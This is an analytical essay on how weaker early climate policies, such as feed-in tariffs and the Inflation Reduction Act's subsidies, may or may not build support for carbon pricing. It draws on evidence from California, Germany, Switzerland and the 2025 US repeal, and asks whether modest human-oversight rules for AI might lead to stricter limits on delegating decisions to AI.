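# Policy sequencing and ratchets: what climate policy suggests for limits on delegating decisions to AI

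## Why governments might start with a weaker policy than they want

Policy sequencing means ordering policies so that earlier ones make later, stricter ones feasible. Political scientists and economists who study climate change developed the idea because governments that promise deep cuts in greenhouse gas emissions keep starting with measures that are weaker, or more wasteful, than the one most economists recommend. Starting that way might be sensible if it makes stricter policies feasible later. The same reasoning may apply to rules about which decisions people hand to AI systems, where a government may be able to pass a modest rule now and a strong one only later, if ever.

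Most economists recommend carbon pricing, which is either a tax on emissions or a cap on total emissions with permits that firms can trade. Both make emitting cost money, so those who can cut emissions most cheaply have a reason to cut first. In practice, carbon pricing has played a limited part. *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) reports that such schemes covered about 13 percent of global emissions in 2016 and that their price levels were generally not stringent (stringency is how much a policy demands of those it binds).

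Governments had relied more on policies that favour particular technologies. A feed-in tariff guarantees producers of renewable electricity a set price per unit supplied to the grid, usually for many years. A renewable portfolio standard requires electricity suppliers to get a minimum share of their power from renewable sources, and often lets them comply by buying certificates from others that have exceeded the minimum. Neither policy charges for carbon emissions, so neither gives factories a reason to burn less gas or households a reason to drive less. This is roughly why economists rank both below a carbon price.

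### Who turns up to fight a carbon price

The standard explanation for carbon pricing's poor record starts with the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in the 1960s that people who share an interest often fail to act on it together. *Collective action* (Olson, 2008), an entry in a dictionary of economics, explains that in a group of ten identical members, each gets a tenth of whatever any one of them wins for the group, while in a group of a million, each gets a millionth.

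Suppose a lobbying campaign costs $1 million and would win $50 million for a group. If the group is ten firms, each stands to gain $5 million, so any of them could pay for the whole campaign and still profit. If it is a million households, each stands to gain $50, and none will spend $1 million to get it. Few will contribute even a few dollars, since one contribution makes no visible difference and each household benefits whether or not it has paid. Olson thought large groups could organise only with "selective incentives", which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person has contributed. A trade union has such an incentive if it can make membership a condition of employment. Consumers have none, and Olson knew of no major country where most of them belonged to an organisation working mainly for consumers.

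This pattern works against supporters of a carbon price. The benefit, a less disrupted climate, reaches practically everyone, including people not yet born, who cannot lobby. The heaviest losses fall on firms whose money is tied up in assets that would lose much of their value under a carbon price, such as oilfields, refineries and specialised skills. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Why Carbon Pricing Falls Short* uses the economists' term for this, "asset specificity", and lists fossil fuel extraction, oil refining and electric utilities among the exposed industries. In *Logic of Effective Climate Action*, Eichengreen (2021) applies Olson's argument to a carbon tax and concludes that those who bear a disproportionate share of the cost will mobilise against it unless someone gives them a reason not to.

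Households also pay some of the cost of a carbon price, visibly, through fuel and electricity bills. Economists count this visibility as a virtue because people try to avoid costs they notice, but it also helps the policy's opponents. Legal Planet's *On Carbon Pricing and Mass Climate Movements* (2024), a post on a blog by environmental law scholars, concludes that carbon pricing is a poor first step in a sequence and generally works better after regulation or subsidies. Australia is often cited as a warning. It repealed its carbon tax in July 2014, at the end of what the Breakthrough Institute's *Real-World Barriers to Carbon Pricing* calls a brutal, decade-long fight.

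None of this means that such policies always lose. The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and their benefits are concentrated or diffuse, which gives four combinations. The Regulatory Review's *Jim Wilson* (2012), a memoir by his former student Paul Quirk, recalls the names Wilson gave them:

| | Benefits concentrated | Benefits diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs concentrated** | interest-group politics | entrepreneurial politics |
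| **Costs diffuse** | clientelist politics | majoritarian politics |

Carbon pricing belongs mostly in the top right. A feed-in tariff belongs in the bottom left because it pays identifiable producers and typically spreads the bill over everyone who buys electricity, which partly explains why legislatures find it easier to pass. Wilson's word "entrepreneurial" refers to the politicians and campaigners who can sometimes rouse a scattered public against an organised minority. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) reports Wilson's own example, the American car-safety laws of the 1960s, which Congress passed despite objections from well-organised business groups.

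Environmental law has more such examples. Melnick's *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* disputes the claim that Olson's logic dooms clean-air legislation, finding the theory "not so much wrong as seriously incomplete". American environmental groups did organise, partly by offering calendars and group discounts but mainly by asking members for small sums for a cause they believed in. They learned to label legislators' votes as anti-environment, which frightened politicians who had assumed that nobody was watching. They and their allies also wrote statutes with strict deadlines and a right for citizens to sue, so that enforcement would not depend on lasting public attention.

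A policy with concentrated costs and diffuse benefits is likely to lose, but a good campaign can still get it passed. A campaign like the one for seat belts is less likely to work for a stringent carbon price. Car safety campaigners could point to victims and blame a handful of manufacturers, while a carbon price also raises the heating bills of the voters its campaigners need to rouse. Quirk adds that Wilson's scheme leaves out whether an issue splits people along party lines, which he thinks matters most in a polarised country.

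### What a policy does to later politics

Governments that cannot pass the policy they want often pass a weaker one. The argument for sequencing is that the weaker policy can change what is possible afterwards. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step*, by the law professor Eric Biber, says that climate policy starts with powerful opponents and no strong interest groups in favour, and recommends choosing the first measures largely for the supporters they will create.

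An existing policy can change the politics of later policy, an effect known as policy feedback. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote in 1935 that "new policies create a new politics", but for decades afterwards his colleagues treated policy as a result of politics and seldom as a cause. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson 1993) reviewed the later work that did study policy as a cause. Much of that work concerned the resources and incentives that a policy gives to particular groups. After the American Civil War, Congress made veterans' pensions more generous, and veterans then organised to demand more. In Sweden, the government gave trade unions control of unemployment funds. Workers then had a private reason to join a union, which is the selective incentive that Olson said large groups lack, and the policy helped to build a powerful labour movement.

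A policy can also set off feedback that works against it. In the early 1970s the United States adopted a series of regulatory laws that each applied across many industries. Pierson cites the political scientist David Vogel, who found that executives from very different businesses came to see a common interest in resisting these laws, and founded or revived organisations such as the Business Roundtable to do so. A first step can therefore create organised opposition to itself. In this case the cause was the laws' breadth, which a regulator might have counted as a strength.

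The frequency of these effects is less clear than the examples suggest. Pierson complained in 1993 that the evidence was illustrative and that nobody knew how common the effects were. In *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, a study of public opinion on the Affordable Care Act (the 2010 American health insurance reform), Jacobs and Mettler note that more recent research has found no feedback in some cases and very varied forms of it in others. Anyone who proposes a sequence therefore has to show why their particular policy would generate support, among whom, and how.

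### Getting stuck, for better or worse

Support that soon fades does little to help a sequence. The second idea that sequencing borrows is path dependence, which some scholars use loosely to mean that history matters. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, prefers a narrower sense, in which each step along a path makes the next step in the same direction more likely because switching to an alternative keeps getting harder. He borrows the political scientist Margaret Levi's image of a tree climber who can climb back from one branch to another but mostly follows the branch she started on.

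He also borrows the Polya urn from mathematics. The urn starts with one red and one black ball. Each time a ball is drawn at random, it is put back with another of the same colour. The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the chance of red on the second draw is two in three, and if that is red too, the chance on the third is three in four. By the time the urn holds a thousand balls, one more draw shifts the proportion of red by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Each urn settles on a stable mix, but a hundred urns will probably settle on a hundred different mixes, depending mostly on the luck of the early draws.

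The procedure does not ensure that the final mix is a good one. Pierson takes from the economist W. Brian Arthur the warning that the option that gets locked in "may generate lower pay-offs than a forgone alternative would have". The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis had objected that avoidable mistakes of this kind should be rare, because in a market somebody can make money by backing the better option. Pierson grants that this argument has considerable merit for firms choosing technologies, but he thinks it has much less force in politics, where competition rarely weeds out bad arrangements, politicians look only a few years ahead, and the rules are often designed to make existing law hard to change.

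Starting small is risky because the stickiness that would protect a good first step also protects a bad one. Pahle and colleagues, who favour sequencing, warn that if a government knowingly adopts a flawed policy, the flaw may become permanent and block the stricter policy that the first one was meant to prepare for. They call this "bad" lock-in. They have some hope that a government could use monitoring and learning to find its mistake in time to revise the policy. Skipping the weak stage would avoid the danger, but Pierson, whom they cite, thinks governments rarely get the chance to jump from one policy path to another.

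It is hard to see how a government could plan a sequence if, as with the urn, small early events decide the outcome and nobody can predict which outcome it will be. Levin, Cashore and colleagues (2012), in *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems*, answer that it should give up on prediction and reason forward instead. Most research on path dependence looks back to explain how people got stuck with something. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. Levin and colleagues instead ask which policy, adopted today, would get stuck in a useful way. They want policymakers to ask what makes a measure immediately hard to reverse, what will deepen support for it among the people it already covers, and what will bring in new supporters. They treat the growth in support as essential and immediate stickiness as helpful but dispensable, since it only gives support time to grow.

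One of their examples is a minor provision of the American health reform that let students stay on a parent's insurance until age 26. A committee could settle it without a Senate vote, and it immediately gave many families a benefit they would not want to lose. They think sweeping one-shot policies mostly fail to pass, or cause enough of a shock to derail implementation.

They ask that a proposal have a "plausible logic" connecting it to later support. That is a fairly weak test, since someone could often tell an equally plausible story in which the same measure entrenches the wrong thing. Later scholars have tried to say more exactly what an early policy should do, such as build up industries that will lobby for a carbon price or remove the particular barriers that limit how strict a policy can be.

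### Overseeing a decision, or keeping it

Governments writing rules for AI can choose between two kinds that are easily confused. A human-oversight requirement lets an AI system make or recommend decisions if a person can review, correct or stop it. A limit on delegation reserves a class of decisions for people, however well an AI system performs.

In an office that handles disability benefit claims, a human-oversight requirement would allow an AI system to refuse a claim, provided an official could overturn the refusal. A limit on delegation would allow only officials to refuse claims, though the system could still sort the files, summarise the medical evidence and perhaps approve the easy claims.

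If the official is busy and does nothing, the claimant stays refused under the oversight requirement until somebody intervenes, whereas under the limit on delegation she hasn't been refused yet. If the system's refusals become so accurate that officials almost never overturn one, a minister can reasonably ask why the officials are needed, and the oversight requirement starts to look like an expense. The limit on delegation doesn't depend on the error rate, so greater accuracy alone is no reason to drop it.

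A limit on delegation is stricter than an oversight requirement and probably harder to pass. An agency that hoped to save on staff and the company selling the system would bear the cost at once, while the benefit would be spread thinly over everyone who might one day be refused. An oversight requirement burdens both less and leaves the system in use. In the comparison with climate policy, the oversight requirement corresponds to the feed-in tariff, which a government can get now, and the limit on delegation corresponds to the stringent carbon price. Would early, modest requirements for human oversight build support for keeping some decisions with people, or would they entrench the practice of delegating them to AI?

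## How support for clean industry can build a coalition for carbon pricing

A feed-in tariff makes money for particular companies, which can then lobby. This is the starting point of *Winning coalitions for climate policy* (Meckling, Kelsey, Biber and Zysman, *Science*, 2015), the best-known account of how an early climate policy leads to a stricter one. Carbon pricing usually lacks a winning coalition, which is a set of groups strong enough to get a policy adopted and kept. The paper recommends building one with green industrial policy, meaning public support for low-carbon industries through subsidies, guaranteed prices or purchase mandates.

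### From a subsidy to a carbon price

Meckling and colleagues begin with Olson's problem, the contest between "the powerful few" and "the weak many" (quoted in Grist's *Want a global carbon price?*). They add that governments that manage to price carbon tend to give polluters so many concessions that the price achieves little.

A clean-energy subsidy reverses the imbalance Olson described by creating a concentrated group that benefits from climate policy. Once a government adopts a feed-in tariff or a renewable portfolio standard, solar developers, equipment makers and their lenders grow. Some older energy companies also invest in the new business, which changes what they want from government. The firms form associations and hire lobbyists to protect the policy. When the government later proposes to charge for carbon, they support it because it makes their competitors' products more expensive.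 Wisconsin Energy Institute's *The best climate change policy path might be industrial green growth* describes this strategy as "Carrots buy sticks" and lists the realignment of existing industries as a separate aim.

The process could then become what Legal Planet's *Building Climate Coalitions* (2015), by the law professor Dan Farber, calls a "virtuous circle", in which each new measure takes business from fossil fuel companies and so leaves them with less influence over the next one. Farber adds that opponents sometimes help by accident. They have insisted that American subsidies for renewable energy be renewed every few years, which has given firms in the industry a reason to maintain strong political networks.

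The weakest step in this argument is that firms that lobby for a subsidy will go on to lobby for a carbon price. A wind developer that sells at the market price gains from a carbon price, because coal and gas plants have to charge more. A developer with a feed-in tariff gets the same guaranteed price whether or not coal plants pay for their carbon. It may want a carbon price for when the tariff ends, but it will probably lobby to defend the tariff first.

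### Nearly two-thirds of 54

The article's main evidence is that nearly two-thirds of the 54 countries, states and other jurisdictions with some form of carbon pricing by 2013 had first adopted a feed-in tariff or a renewable portfolio standard. Hulac (2015), in *Incentives to use more clean energy work best*, quotes Meckling's conclusion that "the vast majority of climate leaders have taken that path". Kelsey told Hulac that cap-and-trade plans had failed in Australia and the US Congress, and that neither country had renewable energy policies as strong as those of California, Denmark or Germany.

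The Carbon Tax Center, which campaigns for carbon taxes, replied at the time that the order of the policies doesn't prove that the first was necessary for the second. Governments might have started with subsidies simply because they hoped subsidies would be enough. About twenty of the 54 also adopted a carbon price without having either policy first.

Governments could also adopt subsidies first because they are easier to pass. Suppose that each year a government has a one-in-five chance of adopting a feed-in tariff and a one-in-twenty chance of adopting a carbon price, and that neither policy affects the other. After twenty years, about two-thirds of the governments with a carbon price would have adopted the tariff in an earlier year. These odds are invented, but they show that the count could have come out as it did without coalition-building.

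Greener electorates may also explain the pattern. Voters who care about the climate may want both a subsidy and a carbon price, and a government that answers to them would pass the subsidy first because it is easier. Checking this would require looking at places that adopted a subsidy but no carbon price, which the count leaves out because it includes only places that ended up with a carbon price.

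### Who paid to defend California's climate law

California offers a more detailed example of the mechanism because its voters decided whether to suspend a climate law, and campaign-finance records show who paid to defend it. In 2006 the state passed AB 32, which required its air regulator to cut greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2020. In November 2010, voters considered Proposition 23, which would have suspended the law until unemployment had been at or below 5.5 percent for at least a year. Unemployment was then about 12 percent and had met that standard only three times since 1976, so the suspension would in effect have been a repeal.

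Voters rejected it by 61.6 to 38.4 percent, in the same month that conservative Republicans won elections across the country. Biber (2013), in *Cultivating a Green Political Landscape*, gives much of the credit to California's energy policies since the 1970s. He argues that decades of support for efficiency and renewable power had built up industries with a reason to defend AB 32. (He wrote this two years before the *Science* article, so California is a case that helped to suggest the theory and can't also be an independent test of it.)

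Oil companies supplied 93 percent of the money for the proposition. They were a typical counter-coalition, meaning groups that organise against a policy because of what it costs them. They and their allies raised $10.5 million, while the law's defenders raised about $31 million, the reverse of what Olson's theory would predict. At least 30 percent of the defenders' money came from people and companies with clear ties to clean technology, including about $3 million from two venture capitalists, John Doerr and Vinod Khosla, or their spouses. Much of the rest came from environmental groups, unions and rich individuals with no direct connection to the industry, such as Bill Gates.

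The clean-technology money came mostly in the last six weeks or so, and it is unclear whether it decided the vote. One poll in September showed the two sides about level, and by late October the proposition trailed by 11 points. But a different pollster had already found the proposition 12 points behind by early July.

Biber's county-level analysis supports the theory less than the donations do. Party loyalty predicted a county's vote far better than anything else he tried. The vote did not correlate with how much renewable energy a county produced or could produce. Biber points out that production figures leave out the firms that design and make the equipment, and that county totals are a poor guide to how individuals decide.

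He gives better evidence that Proposition 23 did not lose simply because Californians are environmentalists. On the same day, they voted down an $18 vehicle fee to pay for state parks and approved a measure, which environmental groups opposed, that made it harder to raise government fees. Proposition 23 also lost in San Diego and in several rural counties where registered Republicans outnumbered Democrats. On some questions about climate policy, polls found little difference between Californians and other Americans.

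So a green electorate probably isn't the whole explanation, but it's hard to tell how much the clean-technology industry added. Its side had other donors and might have won without it, and the opposing campaign, which depended on two Texan oil companies, may have been easy to beat. The donations are still useful evidence for the theory's weakest step, because people who had invested in clean technology spent at least $9 million to keep a law that restricted other companies' emissions.

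### Later tests, on governments and on voters

Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, improved on the 54-jurisdiction count by including countries without a carbon price. They studied the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters. Their fuller working paper, *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (2022), explains that they sorted climate policies into eight types, such as subsidies, regulations, information campaigns and carbon pricing, and six sectors, such as transport and buildings. A country's score is the number of these 48 combinations it has used.

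Fifteen of the countries had a national carbon price by the end of 2020. In twelve of them, carbon pricing tended to come after all seven other types of policy. The researchers also compared each of the fifteen, in the year it adopted its carbon price, with a randomly chosen country that still had none, and repeated the draw a thousand times. On average, the adopters had used about 11 more combinations. Their other policies preceded the carbon price by an average of about 5 years in the EU members and about 18 years in Canada. Countries with higher scores also tended to start with a higher carbon price, though this result depends more on which countries are in the sample.

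Linsenmeier and colleagues don't claim that the link between a country's score and its adoption of a carbon price is causal. The link became smaller and less significant when they controlled for national characteristics, which suggests that some countries are more inclined towards both. They also note that causation might run the other way, since a government that already plans a carbon price has a reason to make clean technology cheaper first. Several large emitters had got as far through the list of policies as the adopters but had no carbon price.

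The sample leaves out Norway, Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Poland, which were among the first countries to price carbon, because the records of their other policies were incomplete. They may well be the countries most likely to break the pattern. A bigger problem for the coalition theory is that the score gives a voluntary agreement as much weight as a large subsidy. It measures how much climate policy a country has tried, which is only loosely related to whether the country has created firms that lobby for carbon pricing. The working paper also finds that recent adopters needed fewer earlier policies, after allowing for differences between countries. Cheaper technology or imitation of other countries could explain that without a coalition at home.

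Most of this research concerns governments and industries, but voters can also block a carbon price. For *Policy sequencing can increase public support for ambitious climate policy* (2023), Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues surveyed 1,511 Swiss voters in June 2021, just before and after a referendum on a climate law whose most contested part was a carbon price on motor fuel. Each respondent rated four pairs of policy packages. The researchers randomly varied each package's carbon taxes on petrol, heating oil, meat and flights, its emissions-reduction target, and its use of the revenue.

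People who said that existing rewards for climate-friendly behaviour had influenced them were more favourable to higher carbon prices in every sector. The link was particularly clear among conservatives and people who didn't consider climate change important. People in places with many charging stations for electric cars were also more favourable, but only to carbon prices on transport. This roughly fits the theory that subsidies build support for carbon pricing, and suggests that their effect extends beyond the firms that receive them.

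But while the researchers randomised the taxes in the packages, they couldn't randomise people's past experience of subsidies. People who already worry about the climate are more likely both to take up a subsidy and to accept a tax, so Montfort and colleagues describe their main results as correlations. In the referendum, 51.6 percent of voters rejected the law, even though Switzerland had run a national feed-in scheme for renewable power since 2009. The government went back to subsidies, and in June 2023 a law built around them passed with 59.1 percent of the vote.

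### The Inflation Reduction Act

The United States then tried the strategy on a far larger scale. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered tax credits for building wind and solar farms, manufacturing batteries, buying electric cars and much else, but it included no general carbon price. Anyone who met the conditions could claim the credits, with no limit on the total. Ted Fertik of the BlueGreen Alliance, a coalition of unions and environmental groups, explains in Phenomenal World's *Energy and the One Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) that official estimates of the ten-year cost rose from $270 billion to about $825 billion as claims came in.

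The designers of Joe Biden's climate law reasoned much as Meckling and colleagues had. Bharat Ramamurti, who worked on the policy in Biden's White House, told the *Washington Post* (Olorunnipa, *Biden's climate law boosted red states. Their lawmakers are now gutting it*) that they had wanted to create "the maximum political constituency" and had expected much of the investment to flow to Republican areas. In December 2024, after Donald Trump won the presidency, Biden predicted that senators from Republican states would stop Trump from undoing the law.

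*Inefficient Policies in the Green Transition* (Dodyk 2024) puts the same reasoning in mathematical form. In the model, most legislators represent districts that depend on polluting industry, so a government that wants a carbon tax can't pass one. It instead offers a subsidy for clean investment, just large enough that the median legislator is no worse off for accepting it. Every district better suited to clean technology than the median one takes the subsidy and switches. By the next vote, legislators from clean districts are a majority, and they pass the full carbon tax. If a government opposed to carbon pricing has taken office by then, the same majority stops it from lowering any existing carbon tax.

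In the model, the plan can fail if clean technology is too unproductive or expensive, or if the subsidy would cost more than the carbon tax will ever raise. Dodyk also finds that the risk of losing power can make a sequence easier to start. Nervous investors claim less of the subsidy, which makes it cheaper, but the sequence is then more likely to be cut short. He thinks the passage of the Inflation Reduction Act makes this plausible. These results all assume that legislators vote for whatever gives their districts the most income.

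In January 2025 the Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress, with a majority of about three in the House of Representatives. Mihan and Fankhauser (2025), in *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy subsidies?*, looked for House Republicans who might oppose repeal. They scored members on the clean-energy investment in their districts, the closeness of their races and their environmental voting records. Republican districts had attracted $327 billion of the $421 billion in private investment announced since the law passed. Fourteen sitting Republicans had already signed a letter against full repeal, and another 18 scored high enough that they might join the opposition. Mihan and Fankhauser concluded that large-scale repeal would be difficult, but warned that party leaders might get even the signatories to vote with the party.

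The leaders managed it. In May 2025 the House passed Trump's tax and spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill, by a single vote, and Congress completed it in July. Of the 20 districts due to receive the most investment under the credit for clean-energy manufacturing, 17 had Republican representatives. According to Olorunnipa, all 17 voted for the bill. Driscoll (2025), in *Laying Green Groundwork*, points out that support for making solar components survived, so the repeal was only partial:

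| Tax credit | What the 2025 law did |
|---|---|
| Wind and solar farms | Kept it only for projects under construction by mid-2026 or running by the end of 2027 |
| Nuclear, geothermal and battery projects | Kept it for several years, followed by a phase-out |
| Factories that make solar components | Kept it |
| Electric cars, heat pumps and home solar panels | Ended it |

Lobbying accounts for some of what survived. Straight after the House vote, 13 Republicans who had voted for the bill asked the Senate to soften it. Clean-energy companies lobbied the Senate Finance Committee at the same time, and the committee dropped a House rule that would have given developers only sixty days to begin construction. The new administration's preferences also mattered. Fertik thinks the Senate's draft reflects the views of the energy secretary, Chris Wright, who came from the fracking industry and likes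 nuclear and geothermal power because they don't depend on the weather. Wind and solar did much worse, despite being the larger industries. *Near-Term Emission Targets Need Immediate Attention in the USA* (2026) reports that forecasts of new clean-energy capacity have fallen back to their level before the 2022 law.

### Why the investment did not protect the law

Defenders of sequencing can argue that the law had too little time. It was less than three years old, and many of the projects it had prompted had not started construction. Olorunnipa notes that few ordinary voters had heard of it, unlike the Affordable Care Act, which survived a Republican attempt at repeal in 2017. By contrast, California had supported clean energy for more than thirty years before Proposition 23. Driscoll believes that the law could have prepared the way for a carbon price "if given time" and wants Congress to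 reinstate it in full.

This argument has some merit, but it's an awkward defence of a political strategy. If a sequence takes ten years, an American government has to expect at least two presidential elections before the sequence is finished. Public support also didn't take ten years to appear.

*Green Subsidies and Local Transitions* (Balkir 2026) provides the evidence on public support. The law gave larger credits to projects in regions that had a certain share of fossil fuel jobs and unemployment at or above the national average. Balkir compares these regions with others that had similar fossil fuel employment but lower unemployment, where projects received only the standard credits. Renewable capacity grew 33 percent more in the favoured regions, or 11 percent more excluding projects that developers had already planned.

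Balkir then uses a national survey of about 60,000 adults a year. In 2023 and 2024, support for requiring states to use a minimum share of renewable energy rose by 5 percentage points in the favoured regions relative to the others. Among Republicans it rose by 10.5 points, from about 50 percent. Construction wages had risen by about 7 percent, which may be part of the reason. The favoured regions already had higher unemployment, so something other than the law might have changed opinion there. But the two groups of regions held nearly identical views before the law.

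If that's right, the subsidies won over Republican voters in fossil fuel regions within about two years, but their representatives still voted to cut the subsidies. Party pressure is the obvious explanation. After Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina criticised the bill, Trump publicly attacked him, and Tillis then announced that he wouldn't run again. Balkir also finds that the change in opinion came from people who called themselves "not-strong" Republicans, who are probably not the voters a Republican representative worries about in a primary.

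Party pressure didn't work on everyone. Five House Republicans from affluent districts in New York, New Jersey and California threatened to sink the same bill unless it let people deduct more of their state and local taxes from their federal taxable income. The leadership gave way because it could lose only three votes. Twenty House Republicans had signed letters defending the clean-energy credits, easily enough to block the bill, but as a group they never threatened to vote no. Fertik explains that the two groups overlapped and that the members in both chose the tax deduction. Dodyk's hypothetical legislators, who consider only district income, would have fought for the credits. The real ones had several local interests to choose from and a party to answer to, and clean energy wasn't their highest priority.

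The credits were also unusually tempting to cut. House Republicans wanted about $1.5 trillion in savings over ten years to offset new tax cuts and spending. In the House version, cutting the clean-energy credits saved about $560 billion, more than any other cut except the one to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Meckling and colleagues counted feed-in tariffs and renewable portfolio standards, which typically put their cost on electricity bills, so a legislature that repeals one gains no money for tax cuts. The 2025 repeal is therefore stronger evidence against relying on subsidies from the federal budget than against green industrial policy in general.

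The repeal also came before Congress had taken up a carbon price to follow the subsidies, so it couldn't directly test whether subsidies build support for one. Balkir's survey comes closer, and its results count against that theory. In regions with larger credits, there was no significant change in support for new regulation of carbon emissions or for stricter rules on clean air and water. People who benefited from renewable energy did want more of it, and they may accept some cost to get it, since the survey question on minimum renewable shares mentioned a small rise in electricity prices, at least in the 2021 wording.

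*The decarbonization bargain*, a study of industry and climate politics, finds that a growing number of carbon-intensive industries have broken with the fossil fuel coalition because they can see a way to clean up their production. They have joined green groups in asking for more public spending on the transition. These allies could help a government keep its subsidies, but they may not help it much with a carbon price. *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization* (University of Toronto School of the Environment, 2026), a study of the United States, finds that starting with subsidies doesn't much reduce the size of the penalties required later, so the government would still need a carbon price or something equally demanding.

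## Sequencing as the removal of barriers to stricter policy

A government with a coalition behind it can still fail to adopt a carbon price. The policy may cost more than voters will accept, the country may have no agency able to run it, or factories may threaten to move abroad. *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, *Nature Climate Change*, 2018), which shares four authors with the coalition article, gives a broader account that treats the missing coalition as one barrier among several.

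They define a barrier as a condition that limits how strict a policy a government can adopt at a given time, and they describe four. Cost covers both expensive technology and wasteful policy design. Distribution concerns who gains and who loses, which affects what coalitions form. Institutions include the skills of government agencies and the power of particular bodies to block a law. Free riding means that one country pays to cut emissions while others share the benefit and perhaps attract its factories.

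### The tightest barrier sets the limit

Each barrier permits stringency up to some level. A government has to get past all of them, so it can go only as far as the tightest one permits. Pahle and colleagues draw this as a diagram. Written as a formula, it is

S = min(C, D, I, F)

where S is the highest stringency the government can adopt, and C, D, I and F are the highest levels that cost, distribution, institutions and free riding would each allow.

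Suppose that stringency is a carbon price in euros per tonne of carbon dioxide. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Barrier | Stage one | Stage two, if the subsidy works | Stage two, if the subsidy also raises bills sharply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 60 | 60 | 15 |
| Distribution | 20 | 55 | 55 |
| Institutions | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Free riding | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **Highest feasible carbon price** | **20** | **45** | **15** |

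At stage one, energy-intensive firms can defeat any carbon price above €20. The government charges €20 and also subsidises wind and solar power. By stage two, the subsidised companies have become a lobby, and the distribution barrier has risen to €55. The price still can't go above €45, because the environment agency can't check emissions well enough to stop firms from evading a higher one. In the last column, the new lobby is just as strong, but the subsidy has raised electricity bills so much that voters will accept a carbon price of only €15. The government therefore has to lower its existing price.

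Training the agency's staff at stage one would have made no immediate difference, since institutions weren't the tightest barrier. At stage two, it would have raised the limit from €45 to €50. A government that looks only at the current barrier will tend to neglect this kind of work.

Pahle and colleagues define a successful strategy as one that makes progress on at least one barrier without sliding back on the others. This is stricter than the formula requires. If higher bills had moved the cost barrier to €30, the government could still have raised its price from €20 to €30. But a policy that moves a barrier from €60 to €15 leaves the government worse off, however many supporters the policy has created.

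The formula also leaves out trade-offs. A strong coalition might get an expensive policy passed, and several mild objections might together block a policy that would have survived any one of them. Pahle and colleagues accept that barriers overlap and that their list may be incomplete. Stringency isn't a single number in practice either. *Starting low, reaching high?* (Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle, 2020) judges it by a policy's targets, its scope and whether its design is likely to meet the targets. In 2018 the European Union raised its target for renewable energy but dropped the binding targets for individual countries, which made the policy stricter by one of these measures and arguably weaker by another.

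A more serious difficulty is that nobody can observe the numbers in the table. After a government has tightened a policy, it is easy to pick something that changed beforehand and call it the barrier. Pahle and colleagues propose a test to prevent this. Anyone claiming that a sequence worked has to show that a barrier existed, how the earlier policy helped to overcome it, and that a stricter policy followed as a result. An unplanned sequence can also pass. They admit that the test is very hard to meet rigorously, and they offer observations from Germany and California that might support or undermine the framework.

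### Cheaper solar power and dearer electricity

Germany's renewable energy law of 2000 set a feed-in tariff, a guaranteed price for renewable electricity. Solar power then needed support of around €500 per megawatt-hour, and a stated aim of the law was to reduce such costs. The guaranteed price created a protected market in which manufacturers and installers could learn.

The 2017 report puts the later cost of large solar installations at around €7 per megawatt-hour, which is almost certainly a unit error. Its source is the German energy regulator's auction results, and the regulator's own announcement (Bundesnetzagentur, 2016) gives an average of 7.25 cents per kilowatt-hour, or €72.50 per megawatt-hour, for a then-recent national auction. The December 2016 auction averaged 6.9 cents, or €69, according to pv magazine's *German PV tender* (2016). The figure should be about €70, a fall of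 86 percent since 2000, not 99 percent. Even in the December 2024 auction, the average was 4.76 cents, or €47.60, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Significant oversubscription in the auction for solar installations* (2025).

Even with the corrected figure, the cost barrier clearly existed and eased a great deal. It's harder to say how much Germany contributed. Pahle and colleagues note that global markets had come to drive most of the decline in cost, though Germany had helped create those markets by buying panels when they were expensive.

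Germany did adopt stricter targets. In the early 2000s it aimed to get 20 percent of its electricity from renewables by 2020. It raised this to 30 percent later in the decade, and a 2011 legislative package added a target of at least 80 percent by 2050. Pahle and colleagues think cheaper renewables were very likely essential to the package. But the €70 price came five years later, so only the earlier part of the decline can have influenced the decision. The Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011 is a rival explanation, since it led the German government to bring forward its exit from nuclear power, which left more electricity for renewables to supply.

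California's record is similar. It also began with a target of 20 percent, raised it to 33 percent in the late 2000s, and in 2015 adopted a target of 50 percent by 2030. The median price of building a large American solar plant fell by almost 60 percent between 2007–9 and 2015. This could help explain the 50 percent target, but most of the fall came too late to explain the 33 percent target. Prices in California were about the same as in the rest of the country, so the state's programme can have been only part of the cause of the fall.

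In Germany, solar panels became cheaper, but people installed so many that the law cost consumers more. Consumers covered the gap between the guaranteed price and the market price of electricity through a surcharge on their bills, which rose from 3.59 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2012 to 5.28 cents in 2013. A household using 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year would have paid about €126 the first year and €185 the next. The increase caused what Pahle and colleagues call a "cost crisis", with substantial public criticism. DW's *Electricity surcharge up* (2013) reports that the surcharge rose again for 2014, to 6.24 cents.

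Pahle and colleagues attribute the crisis to a surge in relatively expensive solar power. Loreck, Matthes and colleagues (2012), in *Short analysis of the increase of the German EEG surcharge for 2013*, found a more complicated picture when they broke down the increase:

| Cause of the 2013 increase | Share of the increase |
|---|---|
| Growth in renewable electricity | 44% (solar: 15%) |
| Paying off a deficit from the previous year | 29% |
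| A larger reserve against forecasting errors | 19% |
| Reduced rates for more industrial consumption | 7% |

Solar's share is small partly because the guaranteed prices had fallen, which offset about two-thirds of the effect of the extra output. This share understates solar power's contribution to the surcharge, because the 2012 surcharge already included the cost of older, more expensive panels, and part of the deficit was a delayed cost of plants built in 2012.

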